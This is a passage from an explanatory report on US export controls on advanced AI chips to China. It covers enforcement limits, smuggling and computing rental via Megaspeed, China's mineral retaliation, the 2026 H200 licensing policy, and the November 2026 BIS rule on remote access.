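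Estevez said BIS had about 175 federal agents for enforcement. He thought that was too few to stop a chip made outside the United States from going legally to one country and then illegally to China. By 2026 the bureau had two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. Estevez considered that inadequate too, but he said agents had to catch smugglers before the chips got there. He also said the second Trump administration had forced some civil servants out and many others had left.

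Estevez nonetheless doubted that smuggling could supply the volume of chips China needed. "A little drip here, a little drip there," he said. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, is now a test of that view. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

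Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Estevez thought renting was a greater risk than smuggling. The Biden administration left office without barring ordinary Chinese companies from renting computing power in this way.

### China's controls on minerals

Estevez blamed tariffs for China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, arguing that China would have responded to the chip rules sooner. The timing partly supports him. China first restricted several rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. But China had already made the kind of direct response he described on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released its third package, when its commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These are critical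 minerals but not rare earths, so the question Estevez was answering did not cover them.

In the autumn of 2025 China widened its rare earth controls. The Wire China notes that this came right after the Trump administration announced that it would extend Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, a step Estevez had considered and rejected. American export controls may therefore have helped provoke that round too, though in this case the controls were the Trump administration's.

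China also began to apply its controls to goods made in other countries, much as Washington does with the FDPR. Estevez accepted that Beijing had learned how to retaliate from the chip controls, even when tariffs were its reason for doing so.

### How the limits came undone

Chivvis and Hsia write that one of the Biden administration's most consequential legacies was treating technology as the decisive arena of competition with China. The chip limits themselves were easier to undo, because Biden's officials had made them through regulations and licensing policy, under a statute that lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a draft. This let them act quickly in 2022, but it also let their successors loosen the limits just as quickly.

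In 2025 the Trump administration also closed the NSC's technology directorate, whose staff had drawn up the original strategy for the controls.

Sullivan told The Verge that in the 2022 planning exercise, "we did not factor in the possibility" of a rollback, because the first Trump administration had followed a similar policy, which Biden then expanded. As late as January 2025 he told Bloomberg that he was not worried about Trump making deals with technology companies to loosen the controls. Estevez said that he and his colleagues did consider a loosening by Trump one of the greatest risks when they met at Stanford to review their work on AI, but by then they had left office and could no longer do anything about it.

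The Trump administration first tightened the controls by stopping sales of the H20 in 2025, then allowed them again. After a meeting with Xi Jinping that year and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800 that BIS had kept since 2022 and almost seven times the H20's TPP. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales.

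The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, the day BIS published it. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider applications case by case if they met conditions that included these:

- The chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- Total shipments to China and Macau came to no more than half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
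- The sale would not delay any American customer's order.
- An independent American laboratory had tested a sample of the chips in the United States.
- The buyer screened its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement meant chips bound for China had to enter the United States first. There they incurred a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Biden's officials had denied using export controls for economic leverage, but Trump made them part of a commercial bargain. Estevez disagreed with the decision but did not reject all bargaining. He compared it to arms control, in which governments give up things they consider vital to their security to get a larger deal.

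Months later, in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

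Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong amount to at least twice the number of AI chips that Wing VC expects Huawei to make in 2026.

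The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing the quarter's sales by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

Beijing's refusal supports Sullivan's claim that China meant to end its dependence whatever Washington did. It also fits the critics' view, because Chinese leaders made this choice after more than three years in which Washington repeatedly cut off chips their companies relied on. The refusal makes the effect of the controls even harder to measure, because the Chinese government itself caused part of the country's shortage of advanced chips in late 2026.

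### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Trump administration tightened one set of limits while another was loosening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there.

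"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760

BIS counts the total across data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over linked buildings. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after it has received its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal position of these existing arrangements could be challenged.

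The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users. The chips used for these systems can often train other models, so BIS will depend partly on what data centres and their customers report about how they use the chips.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Other provisions give chip designers in certain countries fewer ways to show a foundry that their product is not a restricted AI chip. The rule also formally removed most of the AI diffusion rule, which had still been in the regulations, as Estevez had said earlier in the year.

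The dispute behind the new rule looks like a reversal of the one in 2022, when the Treasury was the most outspoken opponent of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement about a rule BIS issued in its own name. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

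BIS will review applications under the data centre provision case by case, without a presumption of denial. Officials can therefore apply it strictly or leniently without rewriting it. Some members of Congress want to reduce that discretion. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chip sales to China.
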